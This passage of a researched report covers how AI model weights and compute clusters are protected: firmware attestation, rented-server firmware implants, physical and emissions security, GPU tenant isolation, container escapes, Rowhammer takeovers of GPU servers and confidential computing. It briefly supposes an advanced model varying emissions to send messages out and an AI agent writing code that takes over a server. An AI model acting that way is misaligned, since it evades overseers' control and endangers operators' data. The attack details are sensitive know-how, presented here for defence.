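Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. Measured boot doesn't stop any program from running. A malicious program that starts late can add to the record but can't erase earlier entries, because there is no practical way to run H backward.

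Attestation lets a remote verifier inspect the record. The verifier sends the server a random number. The protected chip signs that number and the stored value with a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the value with the one that approved firmware should produce. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

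| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Nothing alone; it provides a fixed starting point | Whether the manufacturer built it correctly and kept its keys secret |
| Secure boot | Each checked program carried an accepted signature | Whether a signed program has flaws or is out of date |
| Measured boot | Which measured programs started, and in what order | Whether they were the right ones, until someone compares the record |
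| Attestation | A particular chip vouches for that record | What happened after startup, and what nobody measured |

A root of trust can also check only part of the firmware. On one Supermicro board with this feature, Ivanov found that the BMC checked only its bootloader, the short program that loads the rest, so his altered version of the BMC's operating system still ran. The board also accepted older firmware, which would bring back flaws that later versions had fixed.

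Signature checks also need maintenance because the certificates they rely on expire. Microsoft's 2011 certificates for Secure Boot, the version of secure boot used in most servers, expired in June 2026. Supermicro warned that devices relying only on them would stop receiving security updates for their startup software.

These methods are less effective in GPU clusters for two reasons. Each server contains many devices with their own firmware, and a correct measurement of the motherboard's firmware does not verify a network card's. Servers also rarely restart during a long training run, so a boot record may be weeks old when someone checks it.

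The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require each accelerator to have its own root of trust and reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controlled the server around it. Accelerators would also authenticate one another before exchanging data, and operators would check attestations continuously. The draft lists as an open question whether such accelerators can be supplied in time. Confidential computing also uses attestation to decide when it is safe to send secret data to a machine.

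### A rented server with altered firmware

Some cloud companies rent out bare-metal servers, which give the customer a whole machine without the software layer that usually separates a tenant from the hardware. Suppose one customer rents a GPU server and returns it. The company erases the disks, reinstalls the operating system and gives the server to a second customer.

A customer who rents a bare-metal server has full control of its operating system, and on many servers that is enough to reach the baseboard management controller (BMC). Network World describes a built-in channel between the operating system and the BMC that requires no separate password. If the firmware checks are also faulty, the customer could leave altered firmware behind. Eclypsium demonstrated in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware on bare-metal cloud servers could survive a change of customer.

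The second customer's new passwords don't help, because they protect only the layers above. Secure boot may succeed, since the new operating system is genuine. Measured boot can reveal changes to the motherboard's startup firmware if someone compares its record with a trusted value. But the BMC starts separately, and the server's record may not include it. The second customer could therefore receive a valid attestation for a server whose BMC the first customer still controls.

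The cloud company can also close the channel between the operating system and the BMC during each rental, and reinstall all the firmware afterward. But if it installs new BMC firmware through the BMC itself, the altered firmware handles its own replacement and could falsely report success. A more reliable method is to have a separate chip check the BMC's stored firmware before letting the BMC start. Without such a chip, a technician may have to directly reprogram the chip that stores the firmware or replace the motherboard, which is slow across thousands of servers.

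The company must also stop one BMC from reaching others. Express Computer points out that customers with their own bare-metal servers may still share a management network, so an attacker who compromised one BMC could use it to reach another customer's machines. Customers can't inspect the BMC or the management network from inside their servers. They can ask for an attestation that covers the BMC and for details of how the company separates its management network, but otherwise they have to trust the company.

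### Physical entry and emissions

Someone standing next to a server can bypass many of these protections by connecting equipment to its circuits or swapping a part. Commercial data centers typically rely on guards, badge readers, cameras and locked cages. These measures work well against server theft, but a spy may need only a few minutes at one open rack.

For the highest-security sites, Thiergart and colleagues adapt ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where people handle sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Each entrance would have two interlocking doors, multifactor authentication, and sensors to detect a second person slipping through. Wireless devices would be banned, and guards would have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its sensitive material.

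Under the two-person rule, at least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present whenever anyone is in the room. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, would need an escort. The rule covers physical presence, unlike dual authorization, which covers commands. It would be a heavy burden at the largest AI sites, where hardware fails often and repair staff must enter frequently.

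The draft also covers emissions. Working electronics give off faint radio signals and their power use varies slightly, and both can reveal something about the data inside. The US government's protections against this are called TEMPEST. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient emissions controls outside classified settings.

The draft calls for shielding around the whole secure area, plus shielded racks for the systems that handle the most sensitive models. The racks would have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. A faint signal is more likely to expose a short encryption key than terabytes of weights, but that key might unlock a stolen copy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that an advanced model could vary a machine's emissions to send messages out.

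### Delivered parts and dependence on few suppliers

An attacker who can alter equipment before it arrives may not need to enter the building. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, because high demand has pushed manufacturers to develop products quickly. Untampered equipment can also arrive vulnerable. Eclypsium warns that new servers almost always come with old firmware, and advises buyers to update it and check for implants.

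Thiergart and colleagues would add X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical parts, before first use and periodically afterward. Buyers would also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware and produce valid attestations.

Sampling is much better at detecting a general defect than targeted tampering. If every accelerator in a delivery has a faulty signature check, testing one properly will reveal it. But if an attacker has altered 10 accelerators in a delivery of 20,000 and the buyer tests 200 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered accelerator is about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. The test must also be able to detect the change, and a backdoor built into the chip's circuits could pass an ordinary test while bypassing every other control.

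Buying from several suppliers would limit the harm from any one of them, but few companies make the most important AI hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that this weakens buyers' bargaining power. A customer that needs thousands of accelerators this year can't easily refuse them just because their firmware is hard to inspect. The draft accepts this and asks for diverse suppliers only where feasible, and for other precautions where it isn't. It also advises buyers to negotiate security features while a chip is still being designed, since nobody can add them after manufacture.

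### Cost and construction time

Developers could object that such facilities cost too much, or take so long to build that competitors would overtake them. Thiergart and colleagues partly accept the point about time. They chose these requirements for their first draft because, they say, companies must plan construction and hardware purchases years in advance. They want developers to prepare now so that they can switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to.

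The draft would allow a company concerned only with the theft of weights and encryption keys to apply fewer of the ICD 705 rules than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of algorithms. It requires shielded racks only for systems that handle the most sensitive models.

However, the draft leaves open how much shielding the racks need and whether isolation should apply to a rack, a room or a whole building. A company that starts building now would have to guess, and a wrong guess could be very expensive to correct. The result also may not be as secure as a government facility, because the company's own security officer would certify it.

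The objection is much weaker for management processors. An operator can put BMCs on a separate network, give them unique passwords, and switch off IPMI where nothing depends on it, without constructing a new building. Moore's findings suggest that many organizations still haven't taken these steps.

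## Separating tenants who share the same GPUs

Several customers may share a GPU at once, whereas a bare-metal server has only one customer at a time. A small model that handles only occasional requests leaves most of an expensive GPU idle, so operators often run several such models on one GPU. The models may belong to different customers of a cloud company or to different teams in one laboratory.

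Permissions determine whether a request succeeds, such as a program's request to read a file. Isolation means that one tenant's programs can't read, change or disrupt another's data by any route, including routes that involve no request. For example, two tenants may have correct permissions but store data in the same memory chip. If activity in one part of the chip can alter the contents of another, permission checks won't detect the change.

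### What each boundary separates

Several of these boundaries depend on page tables. A program refers to its data by virtual addresses, and a page table translates each one into a physical location in memory. The GPU's driver, a privileged program on the server's CPU, writes the tables so that each program can reach only its own pages. The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) similarly restricts which parts of the server's main memory a GPU or network card can reach.

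| Boundary | What it separates | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, running programs and network settings | The operating system's kernel (its privileged core), the GPU driver and often the GPU |
| Virtual machine | Whole operating systems | The physical server and the software that divides it |
| IOMMU | A device from main memory it has no reason to reach | Everything inside the device, and any memory the driver opens to it |
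| Time-sharing | Turns on the GPU, with separate page tables for each program | GPU memory chips, caches and driver |
| MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) | Processing units and memory channels within one GPU | Some internal circuits, the power supply and the connection to the server |
| Whole machine per tenant | All processors and memory in a server | The fabric, storage and management network |

Time-sharing a GPU only partly separates the programs that use it. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes schedulers that by default give each program the GPU for 250 milliseconds at a time. A program's data can stay in GPU memory after its turn ends, alongside the data of the next program. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service separates programs even less, because it lets programs from different users run on the GPU at the same time.

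MIG, which Nvidia offers mainly on its server GPUs, divides the hardware itself. Each tenant gets its own memory channels, so two tenants' data never occupy the same bank (a block of rows within a memory chip). But Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that all the partitions shared one cache of address translations, which two cooperating programs in different partitions could use to pass messages.

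Operators can combine these measures, for example by running containers inside a virtual machine that has a whole GPU to itself. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues separated containers on the fabric and reserved a group of whole nodes in Slurm for their Kubernetes cluster, so that ordinary users' jobs could not start there.

### Data left in GPU memory

The simplest failure of isolation happens when one tenant's data stays on the GPU and the next tenant can read it. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, demonstrated this with local memory, a small, fast working area inside a GPU. Some GPUs did not clear it between programs, so a program that read it before writing to it saw the previous program's values. On one AMD card, a program reading this leftover data could collect about 181 megabytes during a single query to a language model with seven billion weights, which was enough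 to reconstruct the model's answer.

The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but Sorensen and Khlaaf did not observe it on Nvidia's. Apple and Qualcomm fixed some of their products. AMD offered a mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running at the same time, but administrators had to turn it on. Researchers had demonstrated the general problem ten years earlier, in 2014, when they recovered images of web pages from leftover GPU memory.

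The remedy is to erase the GPU's memory before the next tenant uses it, as is done with returned disks. This works as long as the erasure covers every kind of memory on the card, including caches and working areas that programmers rarely think of as storage. Erasing takes some time at each change of tenant, so operators who switch tenants several times a second have the strongest reason to skip it.

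### Escapes from containers

A container is a set of restrictions that the host's operating system places on a program. A container needs extra software to use a GPU. On Nvidia hardware, this is usually the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which connects the host's driver and devices to the container as it starts. Part of the toolkit runs with full rights on the host. It also reads settings from the container's image, the package of files that the tenant supplies.

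The security firm Wiz found several ways to exploit this combination. In September 2024 it disclosed CVE-2024-0132, which gave a malicious image access to the host's files. The toolkit checked a file's location before using it, and an attacker could change what was there between the two steps. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and the company released another in February 2025. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, which an attacker could exploit with three lines in the file that defines the image. These lines created a setting that caused the privileged part of the toolkit to load the attacker's code.

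An attacker who escapes in this way controls the node and can read the data of every tenant on it. Updating the toolkit fixes these particular flaws, but tenants remain exposed to the next flaw in the toolkit, the driver or the shared kernel. Wiz therefore advised operators not to rely on containers as the only barrier between tenants. If each tenant's containers run inside a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes a container must still break out of the virtual machine. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, lists container escapes and the choice between virtual machines and bare metal among the main trends in that market.

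### Side channels

A tenant can sometimes learn about another tenant's data through a side channel, without direct access to the data. A side channel is an indirect effect, such as a delay, that depends on secret data or on what a program is doing. For example, if two programs share a cache, one can time its own memory accesses to infer when the other was busy.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that recovered pixels and model parameters from GPUs. One inferred the structure of a neural network from the effects of switching between programs. Another exploited the links between GPUs, so giving each tenant a separate GPU in the same server does not close every side channel. Like radio emissions, side channels are less suited to stealing whole sets of weights than short secrets, such as the structure of a model whose weights the thief already has.

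Protective features can create side channels. On the card that Lin and colleagues studied, a short program took 4.5 milliseconds, or 7.6 if the GPU corrected a memory error during the run. An ordinary user could therefore tell when an attempt to corrupt memory had produced an error, even though the hardware had repaired it.

### Rowhammer

Rowhammer changes data in memory without writing to it. DRAM, the main type of computer memory, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware regularly refreshes each row of cells, typically every 32 milliseconds in the memory discussed here. Opening a row to read it disturbs nearby rows slightly. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a neighboring cell can lose enough charge for its bit to flip from 1 to 0, or from 0 to 1 in cells where a charge represents 0.

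The attacker reads only its own memory, so page tables and permission checks don't block the attack. Smaller memory cells have also made the problem worse. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that flipping bits took about 139,000 row openings in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, but as few as 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Newer chips watch for busy rows and refresh their neighbors early, but they can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers overwhelm them by opening many decoy rows as well.

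Lin, Qu and Saileshwar extended the Rowhammer attack to Nvidia GPUs in 2025 with GPUHammer. They tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that some clouds also rent out, and found only eight bit flips across four memory banks. Those were enough to ruin five image-recognition models. The accuracy of the best model fell from about 80% to below 0.5%.

One bit can do so much damage because of the way a computer stores fractions. The models used 16-bit numbers, in which five bits form an exponent that sets the size of the number. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the number by

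2¹⁶ = 65,536

Flipping an important bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655, which then dominates every calculation that includes it. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect, so the attacker needed the right kind of flip at the right place in a number. The attack used a popular memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker place the victim's weights on a weak memory cell. With a suitable cell, the average loss of accuracy exceeded 99% after eight attempts.

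### From damaged models to control of the server

In 2026, three research teams used Rowhammer to attack page tables instead of model weights. Nvidia GPUs keep their page tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. A flipped bit makes one of the attacker's virtual addresses point to a different physical page. If that page holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can rewrite it and gain access to all the memory on the GPU.

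Lin, Yan and colleagues (*GPUBreach*, 2026) used this access to steal secret keys from an encryption library and weights from a language model. They also altered one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models using the library from as much as 80% to zero. These models' weights were unchanged, so comparing them with a clean copy would not have revealed the tampering.

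The attackers could also reach the server's main memory, because the GPU's page tables can point to it. An active IOMMU blocks the direct route used in GDDRHammer and in GeForge, a similar attack by a separate team. But Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The driver has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's own data in main memory, and it trusted that data. The researchers corrupted the data, which made the driver write where it should not and gave them full control of the server.

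An IOMMU limits which memory a device can write to but does not check the data being written. Driver developers can fix the flaws that GPUBreach exploits by making the driver verify data from the GPU. Operators still have to enable the IOMMU, because without it, the simpler attacks work even if the driver has no flaws.

The table gives the number of bit flips in each attack on the A6000 with error-correcting memory (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits so the hardware can detect and repair small errors. Lin and colleagues compiled the counts for GPUThor.

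| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Main result | Protection in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | ECC off |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Full control of the server | ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Full control of the server | ECC off, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Access to all of the server's main memory | ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Full control of the server | ECC on |

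The number of bit flips varies with the card and the method. GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all of the A6000s were vulnerable, so the first result was not due to one defective card.

GPUThor, published in August 2026 and due to be presented at a conference in November, succeeded by opening the rows that do the damage much more often than decoy rows, while still evading the chip's defense. Earlier attacks opened both equally often. Across four workstation cards, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 550,000 for a leading attack on CPU memory. With ECC off, taking over a server with an A6000 took 1.1 minutes with GPUThor and 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method.

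### Why ECC failed

ECC was the standard defense against these attacks until GPUThor. In July 2025, Nvidia urged customers to enable it, The Hacker News reported. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) said that ECC would repair or report the corruption on the company's GDDR6 cards.

On the A6000, ECC adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error elsewhere in the block. In that case, the hardware flips a correct bit, records a successful repair, and passes on data with four wrong bits.

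This is good protection against accidental faults, which are rare and usually unrelated, so two seldom fall in the same block. If n flips land at random among W blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

n² ÷ 2W

GPUHammer produced about two bit flips per bank on the A6000. Each bank has about 8.4 million blocks, so the chance that both flips would land in the same block was about one in 8.4 million. GPUThor caused about 23,600 flips per bank on the RTX A5000, whose banks have half as many blocks. If the flips landed at random, two would share a block about 66 times per bank, or 265 times across the four banks tested. Lin and colleagues counted 306 of these double flips, along with two triple flips.

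ECC fails largely because an attack causes many more bit flips than accidents do. The number of double flips grows with the square of the total, so a thousand times as many flips produces about a million times as many double flips. An attacker can also choose which blocks to target. Accidental flips rarely recur in the same block, but an attacker can search their own memory for blocks with several weak cells and disturb them repeatedly. They can then arrange for something valuable, such as a page table, to occupy one of those blocks.

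Lin and colleagues could test this with ECC enabled only on their own A6000, because the company renting them the other three cards did not let customers turn ECC on. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it handled incorrectly without reporting it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported a takeover with ECC enabled on all four cards, which is more than the experiment showed.

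A detected error still does harm because it stops every program on the card and forces a reset, which can take about 20 minutes in a cloud. The researchers caused roughly one such error an hour, enough to make a node unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also replaces damaged memory rows with spares, but each bank has only eight. After a ninth error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the A6000 marked itself as defective.

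Detection also came too late to prevent a takeover. Programs kept running on the GPU for about 10 milliseconds after it found an error, and could use the corrupted data during that time. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for an attack on page tables. The researchers used these errors to take control of the server when the IOMMU was off. The one silent error let them take control with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable cells without triggering alarms took about four days, but the final stage took less than two minutes.

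ECC remains useful because it defeats the earlier attacks and makes GPUThor much slower. On the A6000, it slows AI programs by 3% to 10% and uses about 6% of the card's memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud companies that left ECC off by default. Operators can also watch for sudden rises in the count of corrected errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the GPU records a silent triple error as a successful repair.

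### Are large training accelerators vulnerable?

All the successful attacks were on GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The largest training clusters mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found no bit flips on an A100, a server GPU with HBM2e. GPUThor found none on an A30, which has HBM2, or on the GDDR6X cards tested. Several other GDDR6 cards, including Nvidia's newer L4 and L40, also showed none.

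Repeatedly opening a row of memory can flip bits in HBM too. In laboratory tests with special equipment, HBM2 chips flipped bits after about 20,000 openings, compared with at least 12,300 on the A6000. An attacker on a real GPU also has to get past the chip's own defenses, and newer HBM has built-in error correction that can hide single flips. The researchers developed their methods on GDDR6, so a failure on HBM may mean that the memory resists the attack or that nobody has yet found the right access pattern. For example, the A6000 seemed to have only 16 weak cells per gigabyte in 2025, but a better pattern raised the count by a factor of about 7,000 within roughly a year.

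When server GPUs from the A100 onward detect an uncorrectable error, they can stop only the affected program instead of every program on the card, which makes it harder for one tenant to shut down the others. Their ECC still can't reliably catch triple bit flips, so a takeover would be possible if someone caused such flips in HBM, but no published attack has done so.

### How vendors and operators rate the risk

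Nvidia revised its advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research institutions, passed the new guidance on to its members. Nvidia now treats ECC as one layer of protection among several. It recommends combining ECC with an active IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing which users share a GPU. It also recommends its data center products where security matters most. According to CyberInsider (2026), Nvidia pointed out that the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested showed no bit flips.

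None of this has a severity score, unlike the firmware flaws in management processors. GPUThor has no CVE number, the usual label for a known flaw, and Nvidia says, accurately, only that the risk depends on the memory, the platform and its settings. An operator who sets priorities by score could therefore easily overlook the problem. A new driver can't fully fix it. The GPUThor paper calls for stronger error correction and for memory that counts how often each row is opened, both of which require new hardware.

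Cloud companies have said little publicly about how serious they consider the attacks. Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward. heise's *GPUBreach* compared this with the $43,000 that Google sometimes pays for serious flaws in its Chrome browser, and concluded that Google did not consider the danger particularly high. The payment is weak evidence of Google's view, because rewards also depend on each program's rules and on whose product is at fault.

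Research sites have received more direct advice. EGI SVG (2026), a security group for European research computing, advises sites with GDDR6 cards not to share a GPU between tenants. OSG told its members to prioritize machines with several users, especially where those users can run any program.

Rowhammer attacks on GPUs may still be confined to laboratories. Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported one in the wild when GDDRHammer appeared. Container escapes are probably more urgent for most operators, because they need no weak memory cells and work the same way on every machine with the same software. But the GPUThor team planned to release its code on November 15, 2026, after which repeating its work would take much less skill.

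### One tenant per machine

The GPUThor paper also advises against sharing a GPU between tenants who don't trust each other. Giving each tenant whole servers means that leftover data, container escapes and Rowhammer attacks no longer lead directly from one tenant to another, and the operator doesn't need to know which memory chips are vulnerable.

The Next Web argues that the advice to give each tenant a separate GPU conflicts with the business of renting out GPU time, because separate cards make computing more expensive. The objection is strongest for small jobs, since someone who needs a tenth of a GPU for an hour would have to pay for the whole card, or for a server with eight. A large training run already fills entire servers, so exclusive use adds almost nothing to its cost.

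MIG is a reasonable compromise for small jobs on GPUs that support it. Because tenants don't share memory banks, one tenant can't use the known Rowhammer methods to alter another's data. Assigning a whole GPU to one virtual machine, as Nvidia's confidential computing does, has the same effect. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar left attacks on both arrangements for later research, so this conclusion is based on how the hardware divides memory, not on a test.

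A tenant with exclusive use of a server is still exposed to hostile code that it runs itself. GPUBreach and GPUThor both gave an ordinary program full control of a server that had only one tenant. Such a program might arrive in a downloaded software package, or an AI agent might write it. Once it controls the server, it can read everything that any user of that machine has loaded. It can also attack the fabric and the shared storage, where many sites rely on each node to enforce file permissions.

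A laboratory with its own cluster therefore still has to decide which programs should share a machine. Its training code and an agent's untested experiments may belong to the same team and have the same permissions, but the experiments should run on separate nodes that hold no valuable weights. Slurm and Kubernetes can both reserve nodes for these experiments. The operator then needs to limit what those nodes can reach over the network and in storage.

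## Encryption of stored, moving and working data

Encryption scrambles data with a secret number, the key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. This can protect data even when an operator can't stop an intruder from reaching the disk, cable or server memory that holds it. Engineers distinguish between data at rest, which is in storage, data in transit, which is crossing a network or a cable, and data in use, which is in memory while a program works on it.

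Encryption of data at rest and in transit is decades old and usually adds little overhead. Data in use is much harder to protect because it normally must be decrypted before a processor can compute on it.

### One set of weights in three states

Suppose a company wants to serve its trained model to customers from a rented server. The weights start on an encrypted disk. A storage server reads and decrypts them, then sends them through an encrypted connection to the GPU server. That server decrypts them into its main memory and copies them to the GPUs, where they may stay for weeks.

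The table's right-hand column adds confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner should not be able to read.

| Where the weights are | Disk and network encryption only | With GPU confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage disks | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Storage server's memory | Readable, unless the owner encrypted the file beforehand | The same |
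| Network | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU server's main memory | Readable by whoever controls the server | Encrypted; only a protected virtual machine can read it |
| Link from CPU to GPU | Readable | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Readable through the driver | Unencrypted, but the hardware blocks the rest of the server |
| NVLink between GPUs | Readable | Encrypted on hardware that supports it |

A thief needs only one readable copy. With ordinary encryption, the easiest place to find one is the running GPU server.

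### Who holds the keys

Key management covers how an organization creates, stores, distributes, replaces and destroys its keys. In envelope encryption, a common arrangement, one key encrypts the model's weights and a second key encrypts the first. The second key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. To load the model, a server sends the module a request to decrypt the first key, and the module checks the server's identity and records the request.

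Large files are easier to manage when the key that encrypts them is itself encrypted with a second key. To replace the second key, the operator re-encrypts only the first, which is a few dozen bytes, instead of terabytes of weights. The operator can also make every encrypted copy of a checkpoint unreadable by destroying the keys, which is useful after a long training run has left copies in many places.

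In a rented cluster, the cloud company may hold the encryption keys, or the customer may keep them elsewhere and release them for each job. A customer who keeps the keys can refuse to release them, but an ordinary server can't use the encrypted model weights until it receives a key. After that, whoever controls the server can copy the key and the weights.

Disk encryption protects data when an attacker gets the disk without the key, for example by stealing a drive or buying a discarded one. It does not protect against an intruder who has full control of a running server, such as an attacker who has used GPUBreach. The operating system has already unlocked the disk and decrypts files for every program with permission to read them, so the intruder can give their own program that permission and read the model weights.

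Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the keys away from the server. Each accelerator would store them in a dedicated secure component, decrypt the weights inside its own chip, and re-encrypt any data before the server could access it. Current products are partway to this design.

### How GPU confidential computing works

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia has published only general descriptions of the design, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the details by intercepting messages between the software and the chip. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), describes roughly the following process. The "host" is the cloud company's own software on the server, including the hypervisor, the program that divides the machine among customers.

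1. **Protected virtual machine.** The host starts a virtual machine for the customer. Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology encrypts its memory with a temporary key that the host never receives.
2. **GPU startup.** The GPU's security processors check the signatures on their firmware, then block most of the host's access to the chip. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from the host, the share returning a nonzero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%.
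3. **Key exchange.** The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, so that different channels and directions don't share a key.
4. **Attestation.** The virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report against Nvidia's certificates and published reference values. The customer's key service can check this report and a similar one from the CPU before it releases the key to the weights.
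5. **Encrypted transfer.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a buffer that the host can see.
6. **Decryption inside the GPU.** The GPU fetches the data, confirms that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its memory. Results return through the buffer in encrypted form.

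The GPU works on unencrypted weights, so their protection there depends on the hardware barrier and on how hard it is to open the chip's package without destroying it. The system is easy to adopt because customers don't need to change their programs.

### What it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how confidential computing affects performance on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran each workload on the same machine with the protection on and off. The rows below cover several models, so each figure compares a workload only with its own unprotected run.

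| Workload | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% of output |
| Large model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% of output |
| The same model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% of output |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% of output |
| One GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% of output |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10% to 13% more time |
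| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows at all. Most of the avoidable cost comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU. Each command took 15.7 microseconds to submit instead of 3.45, about 12 more. One model needed about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which adds up to

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of it by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it as a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, this cut the confidential run's duration from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

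The losses of 34% to 39% arise instead because confidential mode makes the GPU wait while each new piece of text is copied back to the CPU. Serving software usually lets the GPU start on the next piece during the copy. A patch that hands the copying to a separate worker restores this overlap, but Asad and Grunseid found that released serving software did not yet include it as standard. An operator who turns on confidential mode without the patch may lose a third of the server's output.

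Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Copying speeds between GPUs fell by 11% to 18%, and a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Training slows the most because the GPUs must combine their results at every step. With a 13% slowdown, a 30-day run would take about 34 days. The slowdown is larger with 8-bit numbers because the arithmetic finishes sooner, so the encrypted exchange takes up more of each step.

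These training figures come from a single server, whereas the largest runs use thousands. Confidential mode on this hardware blocks the direct RDMA route between a GPU and the network card, so data for another server has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of that detour. Their 10% to 13% overhead is therefore best read as a minimum for large training runs, and the actual figure could be much higher.

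*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger slowdown in answering requests on the older H100. The study ran two language models on one GPU in Google's cloud. With the protection on, users waited 21.8% longer for the first piece of an answer from the smaller model and 27.8% longer from the larger one. Total output fell by 15.0% and 17.5%, respectively. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower output.) The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 without the protection.

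Wang and colleagues advise operators to start by reserving 15% to 25% more capacity. They did not trace the causes of the loss, so it is unclear how much of it better software would recover.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a program runs slowly. Nvidia disables detailed GPU timing and profiling in this mode because an attacker could use them as side channels.

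### Can the machine's owner read the model?

Cloud companies can use this technology to promise that the host can't read the customer's model, even though the host controls the server. The promise holds only if the attestation is true, nobody can extract the keys, every path out of the chip carries encrypted data, and the approved code doesn't leak the weights.

Attestation is trustworthy only if the signing keys stay secret, because an attacker with a stolen key can produce a false attestation. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's CPU and a memory module.

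- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needed a board that cost about $50. The board behaved normally while the server started, then redirected memory requests so that the attacker could tamper with or replay encrypted data.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recorded encrypted data on its way to memory. Intel's method always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, which let the researchers recognize repeated values. They used these to recover an attestation key from SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs.
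- TEE.fail, from a related team, extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and to TDX and SEV-SNP (the current version of AMD's technology), with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

TEE.fail also demonstrates an attack on Nvidia's confidential computing that uses stolen CPU keys and does not require breaking the GPU's encryption. With a forged CPU report, an unprotected virtual machine can pass as a protected one. The customer's key service then sends the customer's key to that machine, which the attacker can read.

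Intel and AMD replied that the protection they promise for these products does not cover physical attacks of this kind. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia assumes that an attacker may tap the link between the CPU and the GPU, but it excludes sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip to probe its memory. It also excludes outages, since a host can always switch the machine off.

For most customers, it is reasonable for the security guarantee to exclude attacks that require opening a chip, but excluding attacks that use a $50 circuit board is harder to defend. The guarantee is supposed to protect customers from the company that owns the server, and that company's technicians can open the case. Guards, cameras and a two-person rule would make tampering more difficult, but customers would again have to trust the cloud company to enforce them.

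Those measures also protect only one building. An attacker could buy a genuine server, extract its key at another site, and use the key to make another machine look trustworthy. Customers can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from specific processors that they know are in the right data center, but they need a reliable way to identify those processors.

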